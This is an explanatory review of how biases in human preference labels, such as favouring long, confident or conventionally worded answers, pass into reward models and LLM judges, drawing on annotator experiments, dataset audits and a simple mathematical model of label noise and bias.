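# How biases in human labels pass into LLM judges

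## How human labels are used to build automated judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to rank models, to filter training data, and to supply the score that a new model is trained to raise. People used to do most of this work, and developers switched in large part because judges cost less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 19,500 comparisons at under $7 with a cheap commercial model, compared with about $82,000 and 100 days for human annotators.

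Many judges still learned to grade from people's choices between answers, and people make those choices for many reasons. Suppose a user asks whether lightning can strike the same place twice. One answer reads: "Yes. It hits tall buildings many times a year." The other is four paragraphs long. It confidently explains how charge builds up in a cloud, then wrongly concludes that a strike drains the ground beneath it, so a second strike there is very unlikely. An annotator who isn't a physicist and has forty more pairs to label that afternoon picks the long answer because it seems to have been written by an expert.

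A human label is a person's recorded score for one answer, or their choice between two. A judge trained on thousands of such labels may come to score long, confident answers highly whether or not they are right. If it does so because the labels favored such answers, it has inherited the bias. It is hard to establish how often this happens and how much of the bias in judges has some other origin.

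### Three kinds of judge

A reward model takes a question and one answer and returns a single number. To make one, developers start from an existing language model, swap the part that predicts the next word for a part that outputs a score, and train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The labels record only which answer won, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to wins. They usually take it from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In words, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. As a formula:

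P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance of being chosen. Equal scores would give 50%, and adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is 1.70, and the training step pushes B's score up and A's down about four and a half times as strongly as in the first case.

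The formula does not include the annotator's reason for preferring an answer. When the long answer about lightning wins, training raises its score, and it can do so by rewarding any property the answer shares with other winners, including length. A property that is associated with winning but does not make an answer better is called a spurious feature. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested several alternatives to the Bradley-Terry training rule in *Skywork-Reward* and found that the plain version consistently did best, so the rule is unlikely to disappear soon.

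A fine-tuned judge receives extra training on examples of grading, then grades in words or verdicts. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) illustrate the usual method in *JudgeLM*. They gathered 105,000 questions, collected answers from 11 language models and drew pairs of answers at random. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored both answers in each pair and wrote out its reasons. Zhu and colleagues then trained smaller models to reproduce the scores and reasons for 100,000 of the questions. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one grader to give marks from 1 to 5 against a written criterion and another to pick the better of two answers. They then merged the two graders' weights into a single model that does both.

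The third kind, the prompted judge, is a general-purpose model that is given a set of instructions and needs no training for the task. In one prompt, Feng and colleagues told the model to act as an impartial judge and weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They also told it to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants, though a model may not be able to do so.

### How labels reach a judge

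The most direct way to build an automated judge is to train a reward model on the human labels themselves. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) was built for this and contains 40,476 pairs of answers that human annotators compared. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many annotation protocols don't fully specify what annotators should judge by, especially when the annotators are experts, and rely on the reward model to infer the criteria from their choices. The model will learn any lazy criteria the annotators used in the same way as the good ones.

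Prompted judges get their human labels less directly, through preference tuning, which trains a language model to produce answers like those labeled as better or answers that a reward model scores highly. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a simple version in which each training example holds a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, and the model learns to make the preferred response more probable and the other less so. The big developers tune their general models this way long before anyone uses them as judges. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material, as does a July 2026 training summary from Google. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and adds that chats on which users press the feedback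 buttons may go into training. Anthropic does not state there whose preferences the data record.

Preference tuning teaches a model what to write, and a model that has learned to write long answers does not necessarily reward them when it grades. But writing and grading are closely related. Liu and colleagues explain that one can calculate a reward score from a preference-tuned model by comparing the probability it gives an answer with the probability its earlier version gave.

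Labels can also shape a judge that wasn't trained on them, because developers use them to choose between judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared the verdicts of strong models with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. The models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another, and this became the standard argument for prompted judges. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) still calls agreement with human judgments a central requirement. Kim and colleagues trained on GPT-4's feedback, but three of their four tests of pairwise grading used human verdicts. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches human labels is also selecting for agreement with the annotators' biases.

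### Pretraining and model-written labels

A judge can favour long or confident answers without having learned to do so from annotators. The underlying model is pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text before it sees any labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. This rules out the assumption that labels explain everything, but the test covered only single words about values, so it leaves open whether a preference for length or formatting also starts in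 pretraining.

The other rival source is labels that models wrote. The collection of Liu and colleagues, which underlies many open reward models, shows how large this share can be:

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Who chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Listed as "Human"; in fact a fixed rule applied to mostly GPT-4-checked labels |
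| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |

For the Magpie pairs, ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the answers with the highest and lowest scores became the winner and the loser. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored a small model's answers above those of larger models. They suspected a bias and manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores.

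Liu and colleagues credit the WildGuardMix row to human annotators. But Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), who made the data for *WildGuard*, used GPT-4 to check and sort the model-written responses in the training set. People audited a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the question. Only the separate test set has human labels throughout. Liu and colleagues then turned the training set into pairs using the rule that a refusal wins if the request is harmful and loses if it is harmless. That leaves about 9% of the collection clearly judged by people.

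This sort of mislabelling is common, and it matters when tracing a bias to its source. *GLiGuard* (2026) also calls the WildGuard training labels human-annotated. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) refer to the winning answers in the Skywork collection as "human-chosen". Feng and colleagues, looking for human biases in training data, give an example that could have come from the lightning annotator, but it is from the JudgeLM data, which GPT-4 scored. Asked whether eating too many eggs causes diarrhoea, one answer is a plain "no", and GPT-4 gave it 2 out of 10. The other is a jumble of unrelated questions about barking dogs and mattresses, with a correct answer buried near the end, and GPT-4 gave it 4.

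Fine-tuned judges are not trained mainly on human labels either. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) compares four, and attributes the training labels of three to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and those of the fourth to people. More recently, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains its judges on the verdicts and reasoning of a "gold-standard judge" that is also a model. Human biases may still reach such judges indirectly. GPT-4 also went through preference tuning, so its bias toward longer answers may come from human annotators, though the label data alone cannot show whether it does.

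*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that over 99% of its 40 million pairs contain prompts or responses written by models. This figure describes who wrote the text, though it is sometimes confused with the figures above. A person can still label two answers written by models.

### Bias, noise and taste

Random noise is labelling error that points in no consistent direction, and it shrinks when many labels are averaged. If each annotator independently gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong on 16% of pairs and a majority vote of eleven on 3%. Systematic bias pushes labels the same way across annotators or items, so averaging does not remove it. If each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the long wrong answer about lightning, adding annotators raises the chance that the majority picks it, to 65% with three annotators and 75% with eleven.

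High agreement between annotators is therefore only weak evidence that their labels are unbiased. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. That suggests little noise, but annotators who all like long answers would also agree with each other.

Low agreement between annotators is also hard to interpret. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators matched the majority choice of their colleagues in 66.2% of cases. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from carelessness, and some from legitimate differences in what competent readers want from an answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which used mouse movements to track annotators' reading, found that they tend to skip the later part of a response. It still treats it as difficult to tell whether disagreement comes from differing opinions, low confidence or uneven work. *compar:IA* (2026), about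 a French government site where the public votes between chatbots, counts voters who skim and judge by length or formatting as a source of noise. This seems to understate the problem, because if the skimmers all choose the longer answer, their errors favor the same side and collecting more votes won't remove them.

People disagree about where to draw the line between bias and taste. A cook following a recipe wants numbered steps. Many readers want detail, and longer answers are often better because they contain more. In *JudgmentBench*, about 66% of annotators' preference for the better answers was associated with length, but the better answers were also longer, so the figure can't be read as a length bias.

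Researchers have distinguished bias from legitimate preference in two ways. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as favouring longer responses when their quality is comparable or lower. This definition is clear if quality can be measured without relying on the same annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare the judge with people. They measure a judge's skew, which is how often it picks the version of an answer in which some feature has been exaggerated, and hold that it should ideally be close to the human rate on the same pairs. This standard allows for readers who like lists, but it also counts a judge as well calibrated if it favours flattering answers exactly as often as annotators do. It therefore cannot detect a bias that the judge has copied exactly from annotators, which the first definition would treat as a fault.

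### What different kinds of evidence can show

Showing that a judge inherited a bias from human labels requires evidence that the labels had the bias and that they caused the judge to have it. Experiments on annotators can provide evidence of bias in labelling. They can show that people pick confident or flattering answers for the wrong reasons, but the participants are rarely the people who labelled a given judge's data, and the experiments may not involve a judge at all. Researchers can use mathematical theory to work out how a model trained on labels with a known bias would behave, including when it would amplify the bias, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about annotators and training.

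Audits compare a trained judge with its own training labels. If both favor lists, the judge plausibly inherited the preference from the labels, but pretraining could have produced it independently. An auditor who mistakes ArmoRM's choices for human ones will also wrongly attribute the bias to human annotators. Many audits use counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues paired "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress" with a padded version several times as long. Such a pair isolates what the judge responds to, but doesn't show where the judge learned that response.

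Controlled comparisons come closest to showing whether a judge's bias comes from human labels, because they change the labels or the base model and hold the rest fixed. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a bias of known size to the labels, based on the names that sign the answers. The starting model signs with each group of names equally often, so any imbalance after tuning must come from the preference stage. However, an added bias can be cleaner than any that real annotators produce. Comparing judges with human raters on real tasks shows whether the judge is more biased than people are, but the two may share a bias without one having learned it from the other.

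Retraining a judge on corrected data can sometimes show whether its bias came from human labels. If developers only remove the bias from the labels and the judge loses it, the labels were probably the source. Often, though, developers add new data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which an answer rewritten to exaggerate an unwanted feature, such as jargon, always loses. Training on those pairs would reduce a judge's preference for jargon whatever the source of that preference, so a success shows that data can correct the bias but doesn't show where it came from.

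## Experiments on annotators: which biases the labels contain

Researchers can find out what annotators overlook by giving them answers with known faults and seeing which faults they mark down. Other researchers have looked for patterns in large collections of existing human votes. The first method gives cleaner results, but most of these studies date from 2023 and used the weaker language models of that time.

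### Confidence and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first tested how different kinds of error affect the overall score people give an answer. They collected 900 answers, most of them written by language models, to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as going off topic or stating something false. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Using a regression, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and so did misrepresenting material in the request.

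Annotators may care about truth and still give high scores to false answers because they don't notice the errors. The second experiment suggests this happens often. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to requests. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two others asked for very simple or very complex language. The resulting 1,500 answers included some generated with no added instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

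| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The authoritative answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in them. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

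The figures in the right-hand column are rough because the 300 checked answers were spread over five settings. That leaves about 60 per setting, so the 12.5% represents perhaps half a dozen answers. The checkers also knew what they were hoping to find, and Hosking and colleagues concede that the checkers' ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap between crowdworkers and checkers is large in every row, and confidence moved the crowdworkers' ratings in the wrong direction.

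As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written for a different request. Annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a true statement false. They seem to form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of the details. That would also explain why they report fewer errors when an answer has a confident tone, which makes a good first impression.

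Assertiveness scores correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation is weaker evidence of bias than the table, because good answers may be more assertive.

### Long wrong answers and short right ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used answers with deliberate faults. They asked GPT-4 to answer 40 everyday questions in twelve ways, varying the length (about 50 or 100 words) and whether the answer was correct, had minor or major factual errors, or had the spelling and grammar mistakes of someone learning English. They then edited the answers by hand to make sure the faults were there. Some of the errors were obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

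Wu and Aji asked 377 American crowdworkers to compare the answers in pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to judge a sample of 200 comparisons. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every type of answer starts at about 1000 and gains or loses points with each comparison.

| Type of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
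| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Correct facts but faulty grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd annotators rated answers with several major errors above correct answers half as long. Under the Elo formula, their ratings imply that the long wrong answer would win about 58% of the points against the short correct one, with a tie counting as half a point each. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win about 69%.

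Some of the crowd's tolerance of falsehood is probably noise. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08. Annotators who click at random pull every rating toward 1000, which makes true and false answers look alike. But random clicking can't produce a consistent preference for length, and both the crowd and the experts rated the longer version higher for all six kinds of answer.

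Current models rarely recommend Floga, so annotators now face errors that are subtler and presumably harder to catch. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes language models as more efficient and reliable than human annotators on maths and coding problems, partly because the humans may not be subject experts.

### References and formatting

An answer can also look better researched than it is. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) added fake references and rich formatting to answers and reported that both people and models were vulnerable to these changes, to varying degrees.

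Newer evidence on references comes from real use in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). On a public website, people put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer, giving over 12,000 votes in seven weeks. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers, whose coefficients measure how strongly each feature was associated with winning. Having more citations was associated with winning, with a coefficient of 0.21.

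They then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters apparently gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so voters don't seem to have penalized them. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these results are correlational. Models that searched more widely also tended to cite more, and an answer with more links may have won because the research behind it was better.

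*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reaches a different result with a different group of annotators, 102 researchers who judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. Across 12,249 comparisons, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Drawing on a wider spread of sources raised its chances by 1.8 points. Both models in each pair worked from the same retrieved documents, and the analysis adjusts for length and amount of unique content. In a second set of only 169 comparisons, annotators penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match their reference lists.

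So extra references don't appeal to everyone. The researchers had more expertise and easier access to the sources, and the analysis removed some of the advantages that go with heavy citation. Either difference could explain the reversal, and no experiment has separated them.

There is little recent evidence on formatting. In one of Miroyan and colleagues' comparisons, a model without web search did slightly better than the same model with search at tasks such as editing text, where it often used headings and lists, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.077). *compar:IA* raises the possibility that voters also see faster replies as more reliable, but does not measure this effect.

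### Familiar wording

Annotators may also prefer an answer because it resembles text they have read before. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things more and tend to judge text as truer when it is easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting bias in preference data "typicality bias".

To measure it, they needed a number for how typical a piece of text is. They took it from a base model, meaning a language model that has been through pretraining but not preference tuning. Such a model gives every piece of text a probability, and conventional phrasing gets a higher one than odd phrasing. Zhang and colleagues then assumed that the score behind a human label has this form:

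score = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

Annotators tend to choose the more predictable of two equally good answers if α is positive, and don't care how typical the wording is if α is zero.

To try to hold true quality fixed, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same question and had the same correctness rating. For each answer, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), because a total would automatically penalize longer answers. They then fitted a logistic regression to see whether the more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher average, got the higher helpfulness rating.

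The more typical answer got the higher rating more often than not. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. This means that if an answer goes from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of getting the higher rating rises from about 41% to about 59%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness statistically gave somewhat lower values of α, 0.46 to 0.49.

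This is good evidence that typical wording goes with higher ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings are wrong. Matching on correctness doesn't control for clarity, relevance or completeness, which also make an answer more helpful. A garbled sentence, for example, is both improbable under a base model and less useful to read. The correctness ratings also came from people, so if annotators find familiar wording more believable, some pairs rated equally correct may not be.

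Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, taking 2,500 pairs from each and counting how often the winning answer was the one that a base model found more probable. They repeated this with five base models. Two of the datasets reveal little about people, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and another reward model produced most of the labels in the Skywork collection. In the two with human labels, the more probable answer won 52% to 56% of the time for a set of summaries and 56% to 61% of the time for HelpSteer2, compared with 50% by chance. The check did not match the answers on correctness, so even this small preference may arise partly because the more probable answers were better.

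### How the question changes the label

Annotators can express a preference by scoring answers one at a time or by choosing between two. The two methods agree if, for example, someone who gives A a 5 and B a 4 also chooses A over B. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for the same answers and found that they disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons.

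The figure is slightly less alarming than it seems, because Bansal and colleagues allowed three outcomes (A, B or equal) and required the scores and the later choice to match exactly. An annotator who gives both answers the top score of 7 and later says that A is slightly better counts as inconsistent, and the annotators often gave 7s. The inconsistent pairs were also the ones that people saw as closest in quality.

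Some of the disagreements were systematic, though. After looking through examples, Bansal and colleagues concluded that people favored denser answers when scoring them one at a time, but cared more about accuracy when comparing two side by side. If that is right, scores and choices contain different biases even when the same annotators judge the same answers.

Whether people evaluate answers by scoring or by choosing can change which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of several answers. When people evaluated the selected answers by choosing, the choice-trained reward model improved on the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people evaluated by scoring, the choice-trained model improved by 4 points and the score-trained one by 5.

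Researchers disagree about whether comparing answers or scoring them produces less biased labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why annotators disagree, draws on earlier work to argue that choosing between two answers favours assertive or rhetorically striking ones, and that scores preserve more of the differences between people. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that annotators care more about accuracy when they compare. Bansal and colleagues' 500 comparisons are too few to settle the question, and the best method may depend on the task.

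More specific questions help somewhat. When Hosking and colleagues had annotators check for particular errors before giving an overall score, the score followed those errors more closely. Wu and Aji had people and models judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4's ratings then reflected factual accuracy noticeably better, but the crowd annotators' ratings did not improve significantly, perhaps because they didn't check the facts.

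The order of the answers also affects the labels. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment on ratings of text and speech, found that raters who saw or heard items one after another were strongly biased toward the most recent one. Wu and Aji's experts leaned toward the second answer even when both were on the screen together. Position bias is easier to deal with than a preference for length or confidence, because developers can shuffle the order. Each answer then appears in the favoured position about half the time, which makes the bias closer to random noise.

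### Labels without a settled preference

All of these studies assume that annotators prefer one answer to another, even if for bad reasons, but sometimes annotators may have no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many respondents evidently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

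In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset made for preference tuning with human feedback, in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

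Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 inconsistent cases in which the request, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave no real basis for a preference, as with the greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one like a real opinion that hadn't fully formed.

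Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 57% of the cases they sorted. They had selected all of those cases for being inconsistent, so the figure does not show that over half of preference labels in general are meaningless. They expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are, so it is less direct evidence about how people choose between answers. It includes three pairs of requests that have the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

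The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the reason, including these annotators makes the labels more permissive than filtering them out, and averaging won't remove the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues have not yet shown that filtering produces a better reward model.

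Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for these inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that trained annotators also repeatedly met pairs in which it was hard to judge confidently which answer was better.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* indicates how many raters it takes to overcome inconsistency when it is random. One person's rating of a text had a reliability of 0.24, on a scale where 1 would mean that ratings differed only because the texts did. It took about three raters to reach moderate reliability and about nine to reach good reliability.

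### Who the annotators are and how they feel

Researchers usually select annotators for their record of careful work. Hosking and colleagues required native English speakers whose previous clients had approved every task. Wu and Aji required at least 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. These filters exclude careless workers, but they don't test whether annotators know the subject or resemble the people who will use the model.

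Annotators' identities can affect their labels even when they work carefully. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. Sap and colleagues showed that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of people who are Western, white, college-educated and younger. A judge trained on one group's labels may therefore serve other groups less well, though neither finding shows that one group's labels are mistaken.

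*Bias in the Loop* (2025) also found that people's attitudes toward AI influenced how they treated AI-suggested labels they were asked to check, even though the task had objective answers. Annotators showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made little difference. These findings are relevant to datasets such as WildGuard's, where people audit labels that a model has written.

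Identity is much less useful for predicting who will be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' consistency, so a developer can't get more consistent labels by recruiting people with particular traits.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus more on changes within the same person. They propose that prolonged stressful or distressing work could shift what annotators reward, for instance toward answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They call this rater state bias. Suppose rested annotators choose a soothing answer over a more useful one 50% of the time, and exhausted annotators choose it 70% of the time. If half the labels come from exhausted people, 60% of the labels will favor the soothing answer, however many labels the developer buys. Checks on agreement between annotators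 could miss the shift if everyone works under the same conditions.

This hypothesis is untested, and the numbers in the example are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and plan a pilot study, but have no measurements of annotators. They also note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who review harmful content, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs, so strain from one could carry over to the other, but how often that happens is unclear.

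### Bias or taste

Missed factual errors are the best supported bias in these studies. Both 2023 experiments found that crowdworkers do a poor job of penalising false claims. This bias is also the hardest to defend as taste, because nobody who asks how to cope with stress wants a wrong answer, however well it reads. Evidence that a confident tone adds to the problem comes mainly from a single experiment by Hosking and colleagues, but the effect there was large. The main evidence for sycophancy comes from existing preference data rather than experiments on annotators.

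Annotators' preference for longer answers is harder to classify as a bias, because it weakens when extra words are less useful and so is at least partly a preference for detail. Wu and Aji found that people preferred longer answers of every type, and in Search Arena length had a coefficient of 0.33, higher than that for citations. But the Search Arena coefficient was less than half as large for simple factual questions, where a reader has little use for extra paragraphs. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive. Bansal and colleagues found no length preference, though they had capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for one to appear. The effect of length was also not significant among the researchers who judged scientific answers.

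Typicality bias and expert readers' preferences about citations are small by comparison, and either could reflect reasonable taste. Clear writing is often conventional, and a reader may prefer fewer citations because they interrupt the text. According to *compar:IA*, stylistic preferences are difficult to separate from genuine ones when people ask open-ended questions and vote as they like.

One test of a preference is whether annotators who know more share it. The crowd preferred long wrong answers to short right ones, but Wu and Aji's experts did not, so the crowd's preference probably came from failing to spot errors. The experts still preferred the longer of two correct answers, which suggests that many informed readers do want the extra detail. A judge trained only on the crowd's labels could not distinguish these two preferences.

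## Theory: when label bias is averaged out, learned or amplified

Some annotator mistakes average out when a judge learns from thousands of labels, but others pass into the judge and can grow larger. This is hard to observe in a real dataset because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. In a mathematical model, one can set the quality of each answer and the size of the annotators' bias, then work out what the judge will learn.

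### Random slips and a length bonus

Suppose a question has a short answer and a long one, and the short one is slightly better. Annotators who judge only by quality choose the short one about 60% of the time. Its log-odds of winning, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are about 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model would learn to score the short answer higher by the same amount.

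If annotators make random mistakes that reverse 20% of labels, the short answer wins about 56% of them (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and a reward model trained on enough of these labels learns a lead of about 0.24. That lead is too small, but the better answer still scores higher.

If the slips are removed but all the annotators like long answers, the long answer gets a bonus of 0.6. It then leads by 0.2 and wins about 55% of labels. Another million labels would measure the 55% more precisely without changing it. A majority vote of three is slightly worse, since it raises the long answer's share to about 57%. The table gives the share of verdicts that go to the short, better answer.

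| Who decides | With random slips | With the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 56% | 45% |
| Majority of three | 59% | 43% |
| Majority of eleven | 66% | 37% |
| A judge that always picks the higher score | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row shows amplification by thresholding. Annotators choose the long answer 55% of the time, and a reward model that has learned their labels perfectly gives that answer a lead of 0.2, which corresponds to this rate. But a judge that has to name a winner always picks the higher score, so it chooses the long answer every time. Turning the probability into a verdict exaggerates the bias even if nothing went wrong in training.

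Thresholding can also make a judge more reliable than the people who trained it. If their errors are random, it turns a 56% preference for the better answer into a 100% preference. But it can hide a bias too. If the short answer led by 1.0 on quality, the length bonus would cut its share of labels from 73% to 60%, but the judge would still pick it every time. The same judge can therefore exaggerate a preference for length on close pairs and show none on lopsided ones, so its measured bias depends partly on how many close pairs the test contains.

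Reward models tolerate a lot of random label error in practice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 after replacing some or all of its human labels with arbitrary ones, then measured how often they scored the better of two answers higher on RewardBench. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels arbitrary and 76% with half. It fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when all the labels were arbitrary. As the arbitrary share rose from a quarter to three quarters, accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on ordinary chat questions and from 68% to 55% on difficult ones. The drop was presumably larger on difficult questions because the better answer's lead is already small there, and noise shrinks it until a limited number of labels is too few to detect it.

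Although position bias looks systematic, it is easy to convert into random error by randomly swapping the order of the two answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, after this swap, labelling errors that favour one position are equivalent for training purposes to errors that favour neither. Swapping does not remove length bias, because changing an answer's position does not change its length.

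Annotators who work under the same conditions may also make the same errors, which averaging then removes more slowly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators in teams of 200. If the judgements within each team have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among real annotators of this kind. But correlation only makes the estimate less precise, and the length bonus would remain even if all 1,000 worked in isolation.

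### Why labels cannot show which features are spurious

In the worked example, length is assumed to add no value, but a developer who has just the labels sees only that the long answer wins 55% of the time. The long answer may be slightly worse and the annotators biased towards length, or it may be slightly better and the annotators unbiased. Both explanations give every label the same probability, so the developer cannot tell them apart by collecting more labels.

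*BA-DPO* proves that when annotators' biases differ in size, their votes reveal the differences between those biases but not the average bias. If two annotators judge the same pairs and one picks the long answer more often, their votes show how much more that person favours length, but not whether the other person is neutral. Subtracting the same amount from every annotator's bias and adding it to the true value of length leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The developer therefore has to set the average bias by deciding how much users ought to value length.

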